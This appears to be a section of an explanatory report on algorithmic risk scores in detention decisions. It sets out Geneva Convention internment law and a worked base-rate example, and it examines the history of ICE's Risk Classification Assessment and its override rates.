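Selective adherence is the hardest to predict. The Dutch surname experiments found little evidence of it, but an official in a war may have much stronger feelings about a family applying for aid, especially if she associates them with the enemy. A non-match would then give her a respectable reason to refuse them. A state could look for this by comparing how often its officials uphold flags for each group, but it would also need to fully investigate a random sample of flags to find out how many were wrong.

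## Detention decisions in armed conflict

An army that can recognise faces at an aid site can also use the technology to decide whom to detain. During the war in Afghanistan, coalition forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of almost nine million people, and screened detainees against watchlists. Jelena Pejic, a former legal adviser at the ICRC, describes these databases in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*. She found hardly any public record of armies using other kinds of AI in detention, and no publicly confirmed case in which an algorithm made the whole decision. The evidence on risk scores in wartime detention therefore comes mostly from legal analysis and from similar civilian tools.

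### Whom a state may intern

Internment means detaining people because they pose a serious security threat, not because they are suspected of a crime. *GC IV*, an EJIL: Talk! article on the Fourth Geneva Convention, explains how the rules for civilians differ from those for prisoners of war.

| | Test for internment | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | Mainly status, as members of the enemy's armed forces | None of the threat each one poses; a state may hold them until active hostilities end |
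| Civilians in a state's own territory (Articles 42 and 43) | The state's security makes it "absolutely necessary" | By a court or administrative board, promptly and then every six months |
| Civilians in occupied territory (Article 78) | "Imperative reasons of security" | A right of appeal, then review every six months |

A captured soldier would probably fight again if released, and may have a legal duty to try to rejoin his unit. The law therefore doesn't require an assessment of how dangerous he is personally, so a risk score would add little. Software could still harm a civilian by wrongly identifying him as a soldier, because he might then not get an individual assessment.

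Whether a civilian can be interned depends on what that person has done or is likely to do. Taking part in the fighting is serious enough to justify internment, and gathering intelligence for an operation or financing one may be. An occupying army can't intern every young man in a village just because some of them are fighters. At each review, the reviewers must check whether the original reasons for internment still exist, and the state must release the person if they don't.

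According to the ICRC's *Civilian internment in international armed conflict* (2024), the convention doesn't say when internment begins. It also doesn't expressly cover an invasion before an occupation is established, although the ICRC's updated commentary says the protections of Article 78 can apply from the start. These gaps matter because a soldier at a checkpoint may hold someone because of a software-generated risk score long before anyone treats that person as an internee with a right to review.

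### A risk score from arrest to review

Suppose an occupying army screens 10,000 civilians, of whom 100 would attack its forces or help others to do so. Its software labels 80 of those 100 as high risk, along with 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. (These numbers are invented.) Only 80 of the 575 labels, or 14%, are correct, because dangerous people are rare among those screened, as impostors were at the aid site.

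The army interns all 575 people, about six in seven of whom pose no threat. An officer might argue that a 14% chance of a deadly attack is too high to accept, but it is hard to call interning somebody "absolutely necessary" on that evidence alone. The convention sets no minimum probability of threat for internment. Pejic argues that a model should recommend detention only when confidence is very high.

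Six months later, a board reviews the cases. If it sees only the same label, it has learned nothing new, but it may still become more confident. The label is 16 times as common among dangerous people (80%) as among harmless ones (5%), so it raises the odds that somebody is dangerous from 1:99 to 16:99, the 14% chance above. A board member who treats the first officer's decision and the label as separate pieces of evidence will multiply by 16 twice and get odds of 256:99, or a 72% chance, although the officer's decision adds no evidence beyond the label.

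A better review would use evidence that the software didn't have, such as interviews with neighbours. Suppose such a review clears 80% of the harmless people and, by mistake, 10% of the dangerous ones.

| | Harmless people interned | Dangerous people interned | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 495 | 80 | 14% |
| Review that repeats the score | 495 | 80 | 14% |
| Review with independent evidence | 99 | 72 | 42% |

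Even this review leaves more harmless people than dangerous ones in detention. The board would need further evidence, not just another meeting.

Running the software again doesn't help much if its inputs are old. A man's phone records from before his arrest will look the same at every review, even if the armed group he once called has disbanded. Bridgeman, who examined predictive algorithms for an ICRC series, warns that alliances and signs of danger can change quickly in a war, so a model might identify the wrong people.

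The detainee may have the best evidence against the score. If the score is high because he often phoned a suspected fighter, he may be able to show that the man sold him flour. But he can only do so if someone tells him that the calls raised his score, and the army may keep that secret to protect its sources. The board might then wrongly assume that he has no innocent explanation for the calls.

An internee also cannot disprove the algorithm's prediction by behaving well. If the army releases him and he attacks nobody, this is at least slight evidence against the score, but if the army keeps him, he has no opportunity to attack. Researchers who studied bail handled this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, which would be difficult with a few hundred internees in a changing war.

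The same problem affects the software's training. Bridgeman points out that its makers would need to know whether the army had been right to detain people in the past. If they treat every past internment as correct, the model will learn whom officers tended to intern, including any innocent people interned out of prejudice. Officers might then trust the model because its recommendations match their own judgments.

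### Humane treatment and individual assessment

In a 2025 article, Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, argue that humans must make the legal decisions in detention, because the law places its duties on humans and on the states or armed groups they represent. They accept that humans may use AI recommendations. Their position is close to the idea of cognitive agency, but they put more emphasis on how detention affects the person detained.

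One analysis describes a possible "double black box", in which the officer may not understand how the software reached its recommendation and the detainee may not learn even what the officer knows. Uncertainty about the reasons for detention can cause acute psychological stress, so giving reasons may be part of treating detainees humanely. The analysis concludes that an AI system that can't provide meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with international humanitarian law.

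This is a good argument against opaque models, but it doesn't rule out all risk scores. An army could use a short list of questions with fixed points and print the answers, so the officer could see how the score was reached. Official secrecy could still prevent the detainee from answering the case against him, but it can do that even when people make the decision entirely by themselves.

Hackett and Comninos also insist that the decision to intern must be individual. It's harder to tell when a score violates this requirement, since human judgements about danger also rely on generalisations. An officer who interns a man for storing detonators is assuming that people with detonators tend to use them. A reasonable distinction is between what the man did, such as storing detonators, and facts that aren't about his conduct, such as his age and home district. A score based on age and district would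 therefore fail the individual test even if fairly accurate, while one based on his actions might be part of an individual assessment.

Hackett and Comninos are also concerned about humane treatment in the running of the camp. An army could use AI to track detainees' movements, freeing some guards for combat. But guards who talk to detainees regularly may notice that somebody is ill or frightened. Hackett and Comninos also warn against software that filters out a plea for medical help as background noise.

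One proposal is "shadow testing", in which software makes predictions during real operations but nobody uses them to make decisions. Experts can then examine the results without putting detainees at risk. This could reveal obvious mistakes and unequal treatment of different groups, although it wouldn't show whether the people already in detention were dangerous. It also can't measure automation bias, because the officers never see the recommendations. Even if the software passed a shadow test, an army's review boards could still approve whatever it suggested.

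### The case for structured predictions

Risk scores could make detention decisions less arbitrary by applying the same criteria to everybody. Without them, a tired soldier may detain a man on the word of an informant who owes the man money. The software's records could also reveal if one unit interns ten times as many people as another. Hackett and Comninos acknowledge the argument that AI could be more consistent and impartial than people, but reply that a model trained on biased data can repeat or amplify the bias.

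In *Predicting Enemies*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks explores how armies might adapt predictive tools from criminal justice, and raises problems of bias, transparency and accountability. Bridgeman, discussing the article, agrees that these problems matter but first asks whether anybody could build an accurate enough model from wartime data. She doesn't rule it out, and thinks an army should compare the software's accuracy, cost and speed with those of its existing process.

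Much of the gain in consistency may not require a prediction. If every officer used a form to record what the person did, who saw it and whether a milder measure would work, the records would also be comparable. The score is justified only if it improves on the form.

It might be safer to let software suggest only release or an earlier review. A board can still refuse if the software wrongly suggests releasing a dangerous person, and a harmless person it misses still gets the normal review. But boards might come to treat the lack of a suggestion as a reason to keep somebody detained, which would be an omission error. The army could also change the software later so that it no longer suggested release, as a US agency did.

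### The Risk Classification Assessment

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide by early 2013 to help decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Noferi and Koulish (2015), in *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment*, describe the tool as adapted from criminal justice reforms that had reduced detention before trial. Some scholars and campaigners hoped it would reduce immigration detention too. Koulish shared that hope in 2013, but he and Kate Evans later concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that the tool had automated unconstitutional detention.

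Officers filled in up to 178 fields about matters such as a person's criminal record, family ties and health. The software scored the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release, and sometimes a bond (money paid as security for release). It could also leave the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor reviewed every recommendation.

| | What the tool could recommend on custody | How often officials departed from it |
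|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | Detention, bond, release or referral to a supervisor | 21.9% of all cases |
| January to August 2014 | The same, with new scoring | 7.6% of all cases |
| Before 5 June 2017 | Detention, release or referral | Well over half of release recommendations, almost no detention recommendations |
| After 5 June 2017 | Detention or referral | Slightly more detention recommendations than before |

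The first two rates come from *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, a 2015 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. In the first period, the tool gave no recommendation in 18.4% of 228,095 cases. If officers could override the tool only in the remaining cases, they did so in about 27% of them.

ICE had changed the scoring, partly to match decisions officers were already making, so the fall to 7.6% doesn't mean that officers had become more deferential. For example, someone with two traffic offenses in the past five years went from low to moderate risk. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based these changes on supervisors' habits, not on evidence that people rated low risk had committed new crimes. The new rules also left more kinds of case to supervisors, with no recommendation to override. An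 adherence rate can therefore rise because the software was changed to match its users' decisions.

*The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, counted 19 versions of the algorithm in that time. The Intercept (2020) reported that one change, in 2015, removed the bond option. Evans and Koulish add that ICE replaced many of the flight-risk factors with its enforcement priorities, such as whether somebody had entered the country after 1 January 2014, although the result was still labelled a risk level.

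On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment tool. The government said this would bring the tool into line with an executive order against "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine in ten cases.

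Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the recommendations changed in June. The share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the recommendation. The executive order was several months old by then, so it can't easily explain a sudden drop in June. But the flight-risk scores changed at the same time as the recommendations, and Hausman can't separate their effects.

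This is strong evidence that a change to software can put more people in detention, but weaker evidence of automation bias. Officers may have believed that people had suddenly become more dangerous, or they may have understood the change as an order from above. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Fear of being blamed if someone they released committed a crime would have the same effect.

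Officers also readily ignored the tool when it favoured release. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* reports that officers in the New York area routinely detained low-risk immigrants. Together with the high override rate for release recommendations, this looks more like a preference for detention than a general trust in software.

Outside review was weak too. Evans and Koulish found that immigration judges, detainees and their lawyers never saw the tool's result. The tool also wrongly classified some people as subject to mandatory detention. ICE then told them they had no right to a review, although they could correct the mistake only by insisting on a hearing.

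A later audit focused on the opposite error. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 inspector general's report, which found that ICE had released about 3% of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Staff hadn't given sufficient reasons for 71% of a sample of these releases. Because the sample included only releases, it can't show whether ICE detained people unnecessarily on the tool's advice. ICE had also failed to assess a third of its detainees in fiscal 2023, so staff had no recommendation to follow in many cases.

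It is unclear how much ICE uses the tool now. In July 2025, the agency adopted a policy of detaining people who had entered the country illegally and denying them bond hearings (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). Mandatory detention had previously applied mainly to recent border-crossers and people convicted of certain crimes (CBS News, *ICE says many in immigration detention no longer qualify for bond hearings*). If detention is automatic, officials have little reason to consult a risk score. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the policy in April 2026, but its ruling doesn't bind other appeals courts (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*).

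### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Like soldiers and unlike bail judges, ICE officers answer to superiors who can change both the software and the policy. An army could similarly lower the threshold for "high risk" before an offensive and present the extra internments as the result of a technical assessment. Review boards would need to know about the change, or they might think the civilians had become more dangerous.

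US immigration law, though, requires detention for some groups, whereas the Fourth Geneva Convention requires an individual security reason for detaining each civilian. ICE also detains people to make sure that they attend hearings and leave the country if ordered to, but a person's likelihood of missing a hearing is weak evidence of whether he will attack an army.

ICE also usually has better information than an occupying army. It can often check criminal records, earlier immigration cases and family ties, while an army may have only an informant's claim and some intercepted calls. Yet ICE didn't track how many people recommended for release later absconded, according to the 2015 inspection. An army would find such tracking harder, because released civilians may flee or die in the fighting, and it may never learn who carried out an attack.

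The pressure on officials could also be much greater in war. An officer who releases a fighter may lose members of her own unit, so she might override recommendations to release more often than ICE officers did. But an army short of guards and food has reasons to hold fewer people. ICE's override rates can't show which pressure would be stronger, so they shouldn't be used to predict how often a military review board would follow a score.
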